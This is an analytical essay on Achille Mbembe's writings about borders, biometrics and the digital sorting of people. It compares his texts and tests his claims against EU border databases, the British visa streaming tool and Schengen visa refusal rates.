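# Achille Mbembe on borders, mobility and the digital sorting of people

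## Mbembe and the writings on borders

Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian historian and philosopher, has written since 2017 about who may move across the earth, in a handful of essays and lectures and parts of one book. In all of them he argues that digital technology has turned the border from mainly a line on a map into a process that sorts people by their bodies and holds some of them, Africans above all, in place.

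Mbembe, born in 1957, is a research professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He won the 2024 Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for scholarship in the humanities, social science, law and theology. According to Lemiere's *La pensée africaine, indispensable pensée*, he broke the silence around Cameroon's violent decolonization as a student and had to leave the country for it; a French patrol had killed his uncle in 1958, together with the independence leader Ruben Um Nyobè. From 1996 to 2000 he ran CODESRIA, a council for African social science research in Dakar. *The pessimist's optimist*, in the London Review of Books, credits his *On the Postcolony* (2000) with changing the direction of postcolonial studies. He also has some personal experience of restrictions on movement. New Frame's *Africa* (2020) reports that Cameroon, which regarded him as a dissident, declined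 to renew his ordinary passport, and that Senegal's president gave him a diplomatic one.

The border essays build on Mbembe's 2003 idea of necropolitics, which is power exercised by deciding who may live and whom to expose to death. The French philosopher Michel Foucault had used the term biopower for the way modern states manage life by counting their populations and looking after their health. Mbembe replied that this account leaves out the plantation, the colony and the occupied territory, where rulers governed by killing people or keeping them close to death. According to the Norwegian periodical Ny Tid, biopolitics shapes and maintains lives, while necropolitics abandons millions of people to hunger, epidemics, war and flight without needing their deaths as an end in itself. This abandonment also happens at borders, since a state can close the safe routes and so determine who will have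 to take the dangerous ones, without killing anyone itself. The word "necropolitics" hardly appears in the border texts. *Deglobalization* does not use it, and *Bodies as borders* uses the adjective once, in a remark about people who complain that Africa has "too many people".

### The texts and their occasions

The series starts with *Scrap the borders that divide Africans* (2017), a Mail & Guardian column of 17 March in which Mbembe joined the debate on the South African government's green paper, a document for public consultation, on international migration. The column already contains much of his later vocabulary, including speed, enclosure, risk and a new "global security regime" that helps some people to move while it blocks others. In theory, Mbembe writes, people with the lowest "risk profile" can move, but in practice the calculation mostly serves to justify discrimination by colour.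 He also concedes that, to get a continent without borders, "biometric identification and interlinked databases might be unavoidable", which sits oddly with his later critique of identification. That autumn he gave a talk in Abidjan on the cost of borders. According to Financial Afrik's *A Abidjan, l'historien Achille Mbembe livre un vibrant plaidoyer pour l'intégration régionale* (2017), he urged the African Development Bank to produce ideas about mobility as well as paying for roads.

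In March 2018 Mbembe gave a Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Yale. The *Chimurenga Chronic*, a pan-African magazine from Cape Town, printed it that October as *The Idea of a Borderless World*. The column had only sketched a history of movement in Africa. The lecture contrasts that history with liberal political thought, for which it relies on Hagar Kotef's book *Movement and the Ordering of Freedom*. It also introduces the right of abode, a right to settle in a country without being its citizen, which Mbembe takes from Ghana. It mentions the "biometric border" in one sentence, without explaining it. Mbembe also mentions that he has been working with South Africa's Department of Home Affairs on migration between African countries, so he knew the administrative side more directly than the essays usually suggest. A German interview from the same year, Mbembe (2018), in *Körper in Bewegung*,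 discusses similar questions about who owns the earth and who has the power to decide on movement across it.

*The great riddance* (Mail & Guardian, 22 June 2018) protests against Europe's treatment of migrants. It introduces "borderisation", Mbembe's word for the process that makes certain spaces uncrossable for certain classes of people, and the phrase "society of security", for a society that values certainty about who people are above freedom. The text is easy to miss because his later essays have largely replaced it.

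*Deglobalization* followed, in French, in the Paris review *Esprit*. Eurozine, a network of European cultural magazines, published it in English in February 2019, and New Humanist (2019) reprinted it the following winter. *Deglobalization* added a new opening on capital and digital computation, so that the border now appeared as one sorting machine among others.

*Bodies as borders* is the longest and most academic of the essays. It appeared in *Africa's planetary futures* (2019), the fourth issue of the Italian journal *From the European South*, after Mbembe had presented earlier versions at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, a theatre in Düsseldorf, a festival in Helsingør and a conference in Klagenfurt. The essay devotes several paragraphs to biometrics and discusses European border policy together with the future of movement inside Africa.

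On 3 October 2019 Mbembe gave the Ruth First Memorial Lecture, named after a South African scholar and anti-apartheid activist, at his own university. Attacks on African migrants were in the news, and Johannesburg's mayor had been campaigning against migrants. *Blacks From Elsewhere and the Right of Abode* (*Ruth First Lecture 2019*) argues that South Africa polices black foreigners much as apartheid policed black South Africans. It goes through the country's immigration and refugee laws since 1998 one by one, which none of the other texts do, and ends with practical proposals for African states. A week later the Mail & Guardian ran a version under the title *No African is a foreigner in Africa* (2019).

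The last of these writings to appear was the book *Brutalisme*, which La Découverte published in Paris in February 2020. Steven Corcoran's English translation, *Brutalism*, followed in January 2024. The title comes from the architecture of raw concrete, which Mbembe uses as an image of a power that crushes and reshapes whatever it handles. Two of the book's eight chapters, "Border-Bodies" and "Circulations", have movement as their stated subject.

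It is harder to establish whether he has since changed his mind. On 24 April 2026 Mbembe spoke in Montreal with the political scientists Sadio Soukouna and Pascale Devette. The host, CÉRIUM, a research centre for international studies at the Université de Montréal, released a transcript on 2 November. The summary in *Conversation avec Achille Mbembe* (2026) lists his intellectual path, contemporary Africa, the legacies of colonialism, the continent's changing relations with the rest of the world, and politics "from below". The list does not include borders, and nothing in the summary suggests that he has retracted or revised his earlier position.

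### How much the texts repeat one another

Mbembe reuses his own paragraphs freely. Three of the texts are close enough to compare passage by passage:

| Passage | *The great riddance* (June 2018) | *Deglobalization* (February 2019) | *Bodies as borders* (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The border as a name for organized violence; borderization | yes | yes | yes |
| List of border technologies, from sensors to biometric controls | yes | yes | yes |
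| War on mobility | yes | yes | yes |
| The society of security | yes | yes | yes |
| Capital as the world's nervous system; three senses of "the computational" | no | yes | yes |
| Bombing, manhunts, the count of European camps | yes | yes | no |
| Closing call to abolish borders | yes | yes | no |
| Corporate sovereignty; biometrics at length; opening Africa to its own people | no | no | yes |

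The English wording of *Bodies as borders* shows how Mbembe put it together from earlier texts. In *The great riddance*, a society of security has an "irrepressible need for adhesion to a collection of certainties". Eurozine's translation has "uncontrollable need to stick closely to a set of certainties". *Bodies as borders* follows *The great riddance* there and in most of its other passages on borders. In its passages on capital and computation it follows Eurozine, including the odd phrase "transcendental maw". A few sentences are older still. The one about digital technology saturating everyday life and speeding everything up comes, slightly altered, from the column of March 2017.

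In the two earlier texts, "world powers" make certain spaces impassable for certain classes of people. *Bodies as borders* makes an important change by removing the world powers and adding that those people "thereby undergo a process of racialization". Race is now something that the border does to people, where before it was mostly a description of the people whom the border stopped. The drawback is that the revised passage no longer identifies who is responsible.

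By the reviewers' accounts, "Border-Bodies", the fifth chapter of *Brutalism*, is mostly not a reworking of *Bodies as borders*, despite the similar titles. Ekotto's chapter-by-chapter review, *A Dream of Another World*, places borderization, the manhunts, the camps and the society of security in chapter 2, "Fracturing", which closes, as *Deglobalization* does, on a world without borders. The page references in other reviews agree. Tranchant (2020), in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalisme*, locates the "maw" on page 65 of the French edition and borderization on the pages straight after it. Martins (2024), in *Brutalismo*, quotes the list of border technologies from page 71, almost item for item as in *Deglobalization*. So *Deglobalization* is in substance an early printing of part of chapter 2.

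"Border-Bodies" is about surplus people. In Ekotto's summary, Mbembe divides humanity into the solvent and the insolvent, and into the mobile and the wandering, and treats people without money or saleable skills as today's surplus population. *Bodies as borders* had raised the question of what societies do with people they think they do not need, and the chapter turns it into something like an economic theory. Tranchant notes that the idea also extends to citizens, who can be border-bodies at home if the state's violence falls on them there. "Circulations" looks like a chapter-length expansion of the 2017 column. Mbembe opens both with the idea that human mobility will be a defining issue of the century, and in both he complains that governments now see movement in terms of security.

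The texts are successive drafts of one argument, most of which Mbembe had written by the summer of 2018, so a claim that appears in four of them has no more support than a claim that appears in one.

### Essays without fieldwork

None of these texts reports interviews, observation at a border or data that Mbembe gathered himself. He introduces *Bodies as borders* as "urgent, fragmentary, and unfinished reflections", which is a fair description. It cites other scholars for facts about technology. Its account of screening at checkpoints comes from a 2009 article by Louise Amoore and Alexandra Hall, and its account of biometrics relies on a 2003 chapter by Irma van der Ploeg. Both are old sources for an essay about the technology of 2019. The numbers are less well sourced. *Deglobalization* credits the anthropologist Michel Agier with a count of more than four hundred camps for foreigners in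 the European Union, but names no source for its figures on detention capacity, 32,000 places in 2011 and 47,000 in 2016. *Bodies as borders* bases its count of 34,000 deaths in the Mediterranean on "various figures".

Not all reviewers object to the looseness of Mbembe's writing. Martins finds his concepts vague, with no defined empirical object behind them, but thinks this also gives them their force, because readers can fill them with new meanings. Tranchant defends *Brutalisme* more carefully, writing that one could accuse it of picking only the phenomena that suit it if one forgot that the book is meant more to make readers see the age through an image than to describe it.

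The defence covers Mbembe's metaphors but not his many factual claims. He writes that most African migrants move from one African country to another, that hardly any country in the world wants migrants from Africa, and that risk calculations at borders mostly serve to discriminate by race. Each of these claims is true or false whatever the genre, and the essays do not supply the evidence needed to tell which.

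### Biometric checks and risk profiles

The essays rely on some technical knowledge that they don't explain. Biometrics is the measurement of bodily features, such as fingerprints or faces, to recognize a person. A scanner or camera takes an image, and software reduces it to a template, a set of numbers that records, for instance, where the ridges of a fingertip end or fork. Two images of the same finger never yield the same numbers, because pressure, moisture and angle vary. The software therefore calculates a score for how similar two templates are, and whoever runs the system chooses the score above which it reports a match.

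A check of this kind can confirm a claimed identity or search for an unknown one. At an automatic airport gate, the traveller presents a passport, and software compares the photograph on its chip with the face in front of the camera. This takes one comparison and no central database. To identify someone without papers, an officer takes their fingerprints and runs them against every record on file. The person need not have claimed an identity and may not want to be identified, but an authority must have collected the records beforehand.

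This difference affects how often errors occur. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, an impostor at the gate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. But when the software searches a million records for someone who is in none of them, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, assuming the comparisons are independent. Operators reduce this risk by taking ten fingerprints instead of one or by requiring a higher match score, though a higher score also makes the system miss more people who are on file.

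A risk profile rates how likely a person is to do something, such as overstay a visa or carry drugs, using data about them or about people classed with them. The data can include nationality, age, occupation, route and method of payment. An official can profile a visa application without meeting the applicant. Mistakes are also harder to catch than in fingerprint matching, where a better print or a second document may expose a wrong match. A risk rating is a prediction, and if someone is turned away because of it, nobody will find out whether they would have gone home on time.

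Border authorities can use a fingerprint to find a person's file, and the file to help rate that person. Mbembe also tends not to separate these steps. In *Bodies as borders*, he moves within half a sentence from saying that technologies verify who someone is to saying that they also fix that identity "as a basis for prediction and prevention".

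## How computation turns the body into a border

In *Bodies as borders* (*Africa's planetary futures*, pp. 5–18), Mbembe describes three "mega processes" before turning to biometrics on page 9. He thinks these processes will largely decide the future of humanity and the planet. They are the growing power of technology companies, the speed of computation, and a closeness between people that leads to walls.

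### Capital, computation and enclosure

Mbembe uses "corporate sovereignty" to mean that private technology companies have gathered global political, financial and technological power (pp. 6–7). His precedent is the English East India Company, which acquired territory, collected taxes and made war in India. He argues that large companies today would like a similar freedom from taxes and public scrutiny while they keep everybody else under surveillance. He draws on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2018) for the idea of "behavioural futures markets", where firms buy and sell predictions of what people will do.

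Readers learn little about borders from this, because Mbembe gives no example of a company deciding who may cross one. The geographer Louise Amoore (2006) had studied something close to that in *Biometric borders*, where she developed the concept of a border that works through scientific technology, managerial expertise and travellers' own bodies. She examined US VISIT, a $10 billion American programme for checking foreign visitors against linked databases, with the consultancy Accenture leading the contractors. But she concluded that such contracts strengthened the state's authority, which does not fit well with Mbembe's suggestion that finance capital may have become "the new Leviathan".

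Mbembe calls digital computing "the computational" and uses the term in three senses (pp. 7–8). It is a technical system that captures, sorts and processes data automatically. It is also a force that produces subjects and objects, as a credit score can turn a customer into a bad risk. Finally, it is the institution that gives people a common world and a common sense of what is real. In Eurozine's English version of *Deglobalization*, he also says that the system turns every substance into a quantity so that someone can calculate possibilities and risks in advance and make money from them.

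*Deglobalization* then compares computing to borders. Mbembe writes that capturing, identifying, dividing, sorting, selecting and classifying "are not exclusive to artificial machines", because borders do these things as well. Borders did them long before computers, when clerks identified and classified people with card indexes and rubber stamps. If computation has changed the border, the change must be in the speed and reach of the sorting, and Mbembe discusses both in his third process.

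He argues there that digital technology has brought people closer together and exposed them to one another, and that they increasingly experience this closeness as a risk (pp. 8–9). The response is walls, enclaves, camps and detention. Sensors, drones, databases and biometric controls let authorities speed up some people's movement and slow down other people's, dividing the planet into "multiple speed regimes". Borderization is the extreme case, in which a whole class of people cannot cross a place at all.

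### From a hidden risk to a moving border

Mbembe asks why the border has moved from a point in space to "the moving body of the undesired masses of populations" (p. 9). His answer begins with risk, which an officer cannot see in the person at the desk. Screening is an attempt to make it visible, and here Mbembe quotes *Taking people apart* (Amoore and Hall, 2009) on the "unknown, potentially risky body". Biometric devices break the body down into data, and software recombines the data into an identity. Because data from the body seem certain to be true, officials trust this identity and, by extension, all the other data in the same file. A person whose file is wrong then has to dispute their own identity (p. 10). This process divides humanity into risky bodies and safe ones.

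Mbembe hardly spells out the last step, but it follows from the others. Once someone's file contains a high risk rating, any official with a scanner and a connection to the database can act on it at an airport, in a railway station or on a city street, so the person meets the border wherever they go. A fingerprint links the person to the record, but it has no effect without a reader, a database and an official willing to act, so the body does not literally contain the border.

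Amoore's 2006 article contains most of these steps and much of the wording. Mbembe doesn't include it in his reference list, though he may have come across the phrases second-hand. Both writers say that people see biometrics as "infallible and unchallengeable verifiers of the truth about a person". The remark about disputing one's own identity comes from a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, where Amoore did interviews in November 2004. Amoore also quoted Irma van der Ploeg, a scholar of biometrics, on the "intertwinement of individual physical characteristics with information systems". Mbembe used the same words and referred to van der Ploeg in the next sentence. Amoore later quoted the words as Mbembe's in *The deep border* (2021).

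Mbembe's 2019 essay therefore bases its account of biometrics largely on an American counter-terrorism programme from 2004 and 2005. It also omits evidence that the technology worked badly. According to Amoore, the Department of Homeland Security admitted that it had "bought a lot of stuff off the shelf that wasn't effective", and false matches in face recognition were concentrated among black and Asian faces. The pattern of false matches would have supported Mbembe's point about race better than anything he cites.

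Van der Ploeg's own work is also less one-sided than Mbembe's use of it, which covers only the threat from biometrics. Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg (2018), in *Securing Identities*, point out that every biometric check consists of many intermediate steps, which leave room for chance and choice. Van der Ploeg's *Biometrics and Privacy* sets out two opposed views of the technology. Tying a "digital persona" to a single body makes it easier to track people, but it might also protect their privacy, for instance by verifying identity in transactions.

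### Race, speed and uninsured life

Mbembe mainly adds race, speed and the value of a life to this literature, although the first two are partly in Amoore already. She counts racialized boundaries among those that the biometric border draws. She also describes schemes that use iris scans to speed "trusted travellers" through the airport, while at the Mexican border the United States was testing cards with radio tags that could track their holders inside the country. Mbembe extends this contrast to the whole planet and ties it to survival, writing that staying alive increasingly depends on being able to move fast (p. 8). He also goes further on race than Amoore did in 2006, since in his revised definition of borderization the border itself racializes the people it stops. He does not show how this happens in any particular place.

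The idea of discounted bodies is more Mbembe's own (pp. 10–11). Amoore compares the trusted-traveller schemes to insurance. An insurer groups people with similar risks and sets each group's terms accordingly, so high-risk customers pay more but are still covered. Mbembe is concerned with people who cannot get cover at any price. "Only what can potentially generate value counts as life", he writes. Others believe that these people's bodies "contain no life as such", so nobody insures or protects them, and they are the most exposed to drought, famine and toxic waste.

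That sentence is too simple, even on economic grounds. In its review of *Brutalism*, the London Review of Books describes "microworkers" in refugee camps, whom capital exploits even though they do small digital jobs outside ordinary wage labour. A company may profit from people whom a state treats as worthless, so being unwanted at a border is different from being useless to capital, though Mbembe tends to treat them as the same.

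### The society of security

In the society of security, where certainty comes before freedom (pp. 11–12), the priority is to find out who each newcomer is, where they live, with whom and since when, and what acts they plan, "either consciously or unconsciously". Identification then becomes prediction, because no document can record an intention its holder is unaware of. Mbembe fears that the dream of a completely transparent humanity will prove a catastrophic illusion. Migrants and refugees are suffering the consequences for now, he writes, but it is by no means certain that they will be the only ones.

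He offers no evidence for this warning, though some exists. Amoore mentions the American REAL ID Act of 2005, which makes driver's licence offices verify identity and immigration status, so a check aimed mainly at immigrants reaches everyone who applies for a licence. The warning also has a precedent in Hannah Arendt and Aimé Césaire, who, the London Review of Books notes, compared colonial violence to a boomerang that came back to strike Europeans. Ekotto doubts that security is ranked above freedom everywhere. She considers gun control, online legal protections and abortion, and finds the claim more relevant to Europe than to the United States.

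Mbembe moves from prediction to a much larger claim, that reason itself is passing from human beings to machines (pp. 14–15). He argues that algorithms that process information are taking over from judgment, and that "the human brain is no longer the privileged location of reason". At the same time, he says, many people are giving up on reason in favour of gut feeling. His one example from migration, the European fear of Africans arriving in great numbers, illustrates this second trend. He does not describe any machine making a decision at a border.

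### Gaza and the "Israeli model"

Mbembe twice uses Palestine to show where restrictions on movement may be heading. On page 11 he calls the worldwide trend "akin to a universalization of the Israeli model", and he quotes Cédric Parizot's 2018 article on Israel's permit system to explain the model. According to Parizot, the system places unwanted people in times and spaces so disjointed that they have the illusion of living in a separate territory, without necessarily confining them to a territory or keeping their movements apart from those of citizens.

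Mbembe describes Gaza as the latest in a series of places for people whom a state does not want, after Native American reservations, penal colonies and South Africa's Bantustans. In his account, those in charge control Gaza through a "modulated blockade", which lets some people and goods through and stops others, along with periodic military escalations and assassinations. They govern the population by giving up "any responsibility for their lives and their welfare". Mbembe wrote four years before the war of 2023 that Gaza "might well prefigure what is yet to come".

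Parizot's model does not require territorial confinement, whereas Mbembe's Gaza is "an imprisoned territory". Neither passage mentions a biometric reader or a database. So Mbembe's most fully developed example of confinement, as he describes it, does not depend on the technology that is supposed to have transformed the border.

In April 2020, a few months before Mbembe was due to open the Ruhrtriennale, a publicly funded festival in Germany, the German government's antisemitism commissioner, Felix Klein, accused him of "Israel-focused antisemitism". The accusation concerned a 2016 essay that made a similar comparison, calling Israel a settler colony and likening its control of Palestinians to apartheid. More than thirty cultural institutions defended him in an open letter, arguing that Germany's historical responsibility was no reason to dismiss other histories of oppression. The London Review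 of Books calls the accusation a wilful misreading.

### What the word "border" still covers

*Bodies as borders* says that borders are increasingly the name for "the organised violence" beneath capitalism and the world order (p. 9). *Deglobalization* gives examples ranging from a child in a cage and humiliating waits at consulates to cluster bombs and uranium ammunition. If all of these are borders, it is hard to think of any organized violence that is not one, and calling something a border no longer tells us anything about it. Martins points out that readers can fill Mbembe's vague concepts with new meanings, but this does little to help anyone decide whether a particular visa rule is part of the problem.

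Mbembe's texts do allow a reply. He says that "borderization" is the more exact word, and its definition is narrow enough to use. It covers a visa office that turns away nearly everyone from one country, because this makes a space uncrossable for a class of people, but it covers a cluster bomb only if the bomb closes a way through. Tazzioli (2024) makes a similar correction in *If the border is not a downstream of technology*. She notes that some borders keep people out of a country, while others sort those inside it into racial hierarchies of exploited labour or obstruct their access to rights, so she prefers to speak of "bordering mechanisms" rather than "borders as such". Her term is as broad as Mbembe's, but it prompts readers to ask which mechanism is at work and who operates it.

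Mbembe often does not say who runs the systems he describes. In *Deglobalization* the border works "in and of itself, anonymous and impersonal". In *Digitality and Decolonization*, the anthropologist Victoria Bernal (2021) criticizes the same omission in a lecture on knowledge and technology that Mbembe gave in 2016. Bernal objects that he treats digital culture as if everyone shared in it equally, when power over it lies with particular countries, notably the United States and China, and with companies such as Google and Facebook. The objection applies less strongly to *Bodies as borders*, where Mbembe blames an alliance of military power, contractors and "tech giants" (p. 10) and accuses Europe of funding militias in Libya (p. 16), although he still names no technology company, border agency or database.

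### Identity checks and risk clusters

Mbembe's slide from verifying identity to predicting conduct has a stronger defence than the one sentence he gives it. US VISIT joined the two. It connected fingerprints to more than twenty databases, including police, health, financial and travel records, and Amoore argued that a secure fingerprint match made all the attached data look equally secure. A doubtful tip-off or an old clerical error gains credibility from being in the same file as a fingerprint. Verification and prediction remain distinct steps, but the first lends authority to the second, as Mbembe says (p. 10).

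By 2021 Amoore thought that border control was moving away from this arrangement. In an older program, an expert might have written a rule that rates the risk as high if a traveller has nationality X and has made journey Y. A machine-learning system starts without such a rule. It learns from past cases which features tend to occur together and sorts people into clusters, whose edges shift as new data come in. In the Eurozine interview *The politics of artificial intelligence*, Amoore gives records of past travel as an example of the data such systems learn from. The system matches people to the nearest cluster instead of establishing who they are, and it can do this without a fingerprint.

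Amoore says outright that this goes beyond what Mbembe describes. She also withdraws part of her own earlier argument. She had claimed, as Mbembe's title does, that moving bodies carry the border, but she now writes that this "has not quite been borne out" because the border sits in the algorithm. The difference affects how people can contest a decision. A traveller whom the software has confused with someone else may be able to prove the mistake, and Mbembe's picture of people left to dispute their own identity fits this case. It does not fit people judged by their closeness to a cluster, who cannot show that they are far from it when its boundaries keep moving and no one has written down its criteria.

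Amoore's main example is less convincing than her distinction. In April 2019 the Sri Lankan authorities published a photograph of Amara Majeed, an American student and activist, as a suspect in the Easter Sunday bombings, after face-recognition software had wrongly matched her. Amoore argues that another kind of recognition was also involved, one that could turn words from Majeed's public letters, such as "activist" and "Muslim", into signs of a threat, but she presents no evidence that the police analysed anything Majeed had written. The known error is an ordinary false match, which Mbembe's essay covers adequately.

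Amoore and Mbembe are closer on race than on biometrics. Amoore argues that a system can produce racial groupings even after its operators have removed race from the data, because travel patterns and lengths of stay will reproduce them. Mbembe states that people are racialized through the border, but his essay does not explain how, and Amoore's argument supplies a mechanism.

### Migrants as agents

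Migrants in these texts mostly have things done to them. *Deglobalization* calls them "hollow crypts" that hold the fantasies of a frightened age, though Mbembe is describing how Europeans see them. In both essays people flee ruined places and get into Europe uninvited, or go from one African country to another, but neither essay describes how a migrant chooses a route or gets past an official. Amoore had warned against this kind of writing in 2006, arguing that critics who overstate technology's grip on life help to secure its authority. She gave the example of the British artist Heath Bunting, who crossed twenty international borders without papers and put the routes online, with advice about thin ice and armed guards. An artist takes smaller risks than a refugee, but Bunting's journeys show that the system had gaps.

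In her own fieldwork, Bernal found that Eritreans abroad took up the internet early because they already had strong networks across countries, and that they adapted media no one had designed for them to their own political purposes. After Edward Snowden disclosed American mass surveillance in 2013, she shifted her attention to what states and companies do with the same tools. She thought Mbembe's lecture was too optimistic about mobile phones in Africa and asked him, "What happens when necropolitics are digitized?" *Bodies as borders* could be read as his answer, but it leaves out the inventive phone users of 2016. Neither text discusses migrants whose phones help them find their way but also reveal their location, though they are relevant to both.

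Mbembe does offer a reply when he writes that discounted bodies "exceed all attempts to contain them" and calls them "movements and events" (pp. 10–11). His early historical work makes the case more fully. According to the London Review of Books, his 1996 book on the anticolonial underground in southern Cameroon showed people who took posts in the colonial administration without submitting to it, and who sometimes used those posts to undermine colonial rule. The border essays contain no such research. Mbembe gives no example to support his sentence about exceeding containment, and goes straight on to the bodies' exposure to the world outside them.

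## What border databases and visa records show

Mbembe argues that digital systems sort people at borders, that this sorting stops some of them from moving, and that Africans bear most of the burden. Each claim can be checked, but evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a database can hold the fingerprints of millions of people who travel freely, and a consulate can refuse half of a country's applicants using only a clerk and paper files.

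### The European Union's databases

The European Union has the most thoroughly documented set of border databases, and its laws specify whose biometric data officials may record. Three of the four systems below are in use, and the fourth, ETIAS, is a planned online travel authorization.

| System | Whom it covers | Biometric data | How long records last | Automated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Non-EU visitors on short stays | Face at any age; fingerprints from age 12 if the visitor needs no visa | Three years after exit, five if no exit is on file | Counts days of stay and flags overstayers |
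| Visa Information System | Visa applicants | Photograph; fingerprints from age 12, or from six under a 2021 revision | Five years | The revision adds risk indicators |
| Eurodac, as recast in 2024 | Asylum applicants, people caught crossing or staying without permission, people rescued at sea | Face and fingerprints from age six | Ten years for asylum applicants, five for most others | Searches for earlier records; no risk score |
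| ETIAS | Visitors who need no visa | None | Up to three years, or five after a refusal | Risk indicators |

Eurodac has changed more than the other databases. It began as a register of fingerprints from people aged 14 and over, used to determine which country should handle an asylum claim. The recast law, which applies from June 2026, lowers the age to six, adds facial images and extends the storage period for people caught crossing a border irregularly from 18 months to five years. Mbembe's description of a body that carries its file from place to place fits Eurodac better than it fits any other European system. Police in one country can use Eurodac to find where another country first recorded a person.

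Under ETIAS, software would compare each application with "specific risk indicators", combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The law forbids indicators based on race or ethnic origin. It also forbids automatic refusals, so an official must examine any application the software flags. According to the Government of the Netherlands, people from 59 visa-exempt countries will need the authorization. Only two of those countries, Mauritius and Seychelles, are African. Europe's most explicit profiling system for travellers will therefore assess Americans and Brazilians but hardly any Africans, because most Africans must apply for visas instead. ETIAS is not running yet. The European Commission says it will set a date "once all conditions are in place", according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. Rowland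 (2026), writing in *ETIAS*, thought by October that a 2026 launch was unlikely.

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps with digital records. CDE Almería's *El sistema de entrada y salida está en pleno funcionamiento* reports more than 145 million entries and exits since October 2025. The EU declared the system fully operational on 10 April 2026, but Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, reported in September that nine countries had permission to delay full enforcement.

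These laws and totals show that digital systems record and sort people on a very large scale, but not that the sorting stops anyone.

### Whom border guards turn back

The EES also records refusals of entry. The *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases, lists 19,985 refusals between January and March 2026. Ukrainians account for 4,771, Albanians for 2,245 and Moldovans for 1,706. The refusals listed in the annex for African nationalities add up to 1,239, or about 6 per cent of the total.

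These figures are a poor test of the claim that Africans bear most of the burden, although they appear to contradict it. Citizens of Ukraine, Albania and Moldova can travel to the border without a visa, so a guard is often the first official to assess them. Most Africans must first get a visa from a consulate and then board with an airline that risks a fine if it carries someone without one. Anyone stopped at either stage never appears in the EES. The report also doesn't give the number of arrivals by nationality, so readers can't use it to calculate how likely a Senegalese or a Ukrainian traveller is to be turned back.

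The most common ground for refusal, with 7,202 cases, was that the traveller had not justified the purpose and conditions of the stay, which is mostly a guard's judgement. Alerts in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, were the stated reason in 2,705 cases, and alerts in national registers in another 342, together roughly 15 per cent of refusals. Only 17 cases involved travellers who would not give biometric data. A further 4,353 concerned people who had already stayed three months out of six. The EES should eventually calculate this automatically, but during the roll-out its calculator was so unreliable that the law required officials to disregard it.

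Two smaller tables in the report come closer to what Mbembe calls a speed regime. Authorities revoked 665 authorizations to stay, 143 of them (22 per cent) held by Africans. That is much higher than the African share of refusals, although the numbers are small and Egyptians alone account for 46. Authorities also extended 11,885 stays, 79 per cent of them for Americans, Canadians and Japanese and 0.6 per cent for Africans. The legal basis for these extensions is a provision for older visa-waiver agreements between individual countries, so diplomats created this advantage and the database only records who uses it.

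Few travellers are turned away at the border. According to The Connexion's *EES*, the Commission counted 43,728 refusals among about 110 million people crossing the external borders, or about one in 2,500. The 110 million includes EU citizens, whom guards can hardly ever refuse, so the rate for foreigners must be higher.

### The British streaming tool

Most Africans meet the European border at a consulate, and the best-known case of software rating their visa applications is in Britain. From 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated each application green, amber or red, which determined how closely officials examined it. Officials processed green applications quickly and spent more time on red ones, which they viewed with more suspicion and had to give more justification for approving. People made the final decisions, but in 2017 the government's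 chief inspector of borders warned that the rating could in effect become the decision.

The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky, and applicants with those nationalities received a worse colour rating whatever their own record. It compiled the list partly from "adverse events" linked to each nationality, which included earlier visa refusals as well as breaches of immigration rules.

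This created a loop. Suppose that two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and that both groups are equally likely to obey the rules. Suppose also that officials refuse 10 per cent of applicants after an ordinary check and 20 per cent after a close one, because a longer search turns up more missing papers and more reasons for doubt. If only the first country is on the list for close checks, officials will refuse 200 of its applicants and 100 of the other country's. An analyst who treats refusals as a sign of risk will then conclude that the first country is twice as risky and keep it on the list. The error persists because nobody learns how the refused applicants would have behaved.

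The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court as racially discriminatory. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to redesign it, looking at unconscious bias and the use of nationality. It did not accept the allegations, and no judge ruled on them. British equality law lets ministers authorize some discrimination by nationality in immigration matters, so the outcome was uncertain. *Digital Racial Borders*, a scholarly article on migration technology, argues more broadly that the law in liberal democracies often permits racial discrimination in ordinary border control.

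The streaming tool is strong evidence for Mbembe's claim about sorting. It also shows one way a border could produce the racial difference it appears to detect, as he says borders do. This evidence does not show how many people the tool kept out, because a researcher would need to know what officials would have decided about the same applications without the colours. The tool's withdrawal might have served as a natural experiment, but the pandemic disrupted travel and visa processing at the same time.

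The Netherlands had a similar system. In April 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using variables that included nationality, sex and age. Applications with high scores went to an "intensive track" with more checks and longer delays. The ministry's own data protection officer had warned of discrimination. The ministry defended the system by saying that officials, not the software, decided each case. The British example weakens this defence because it shows how a score can influence the officials who decide.

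After withdrawing its tool, the Home Office said it would use an interim process that ignored nationality and considered individual factors such as previous travel. Britain and the Netherlands both still use nationality earlier, to decide who needs a visa at all. The revised Visa Information System is also meant to give all Schengen countries, including the Netherlands, a common set of risk indicators. The feedback loop could recur there and in ETIAS, whose rules allow officials to derive risk indicators from statistics on "abnormal rates" of overstaying and refusal.

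### What the refusal rates can show

The Commission publishes the number of short-stay visas that Schengen consulates refuse in each country. These are some of its rates for 2024:

| Where people applied | Share refused (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Senegal | 46.8 |
| Nigeria | 45.9 |
| Ghana | 45.5 |
| Algeria | 35.0 |
| Bangladesh | 54.9 |
| Pakistan | 47.5 |
| India | 15.0 |
| China | 4.6 |
| All countries | 14.8 |

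Consulates in Ghana refused three times as large a share of applicants as those in India, a gap of 30.5 percentage points, although the two countries have broadly similar average incomes. Nigeria's refusal rate is 31.1 points above the worldwide rate. Applicants in Dakar or Lagos had only a slightly better than even chance of getting a visa, which supports Mbembe's claim that the system holds many Africans in place. Pakistan and Bangladesh fit his account less well, because their refusal rates are higher than those of the four African countries in the table. Anyone who argues that Africans are the main target has to explain why some South Asians fare at least as badly.

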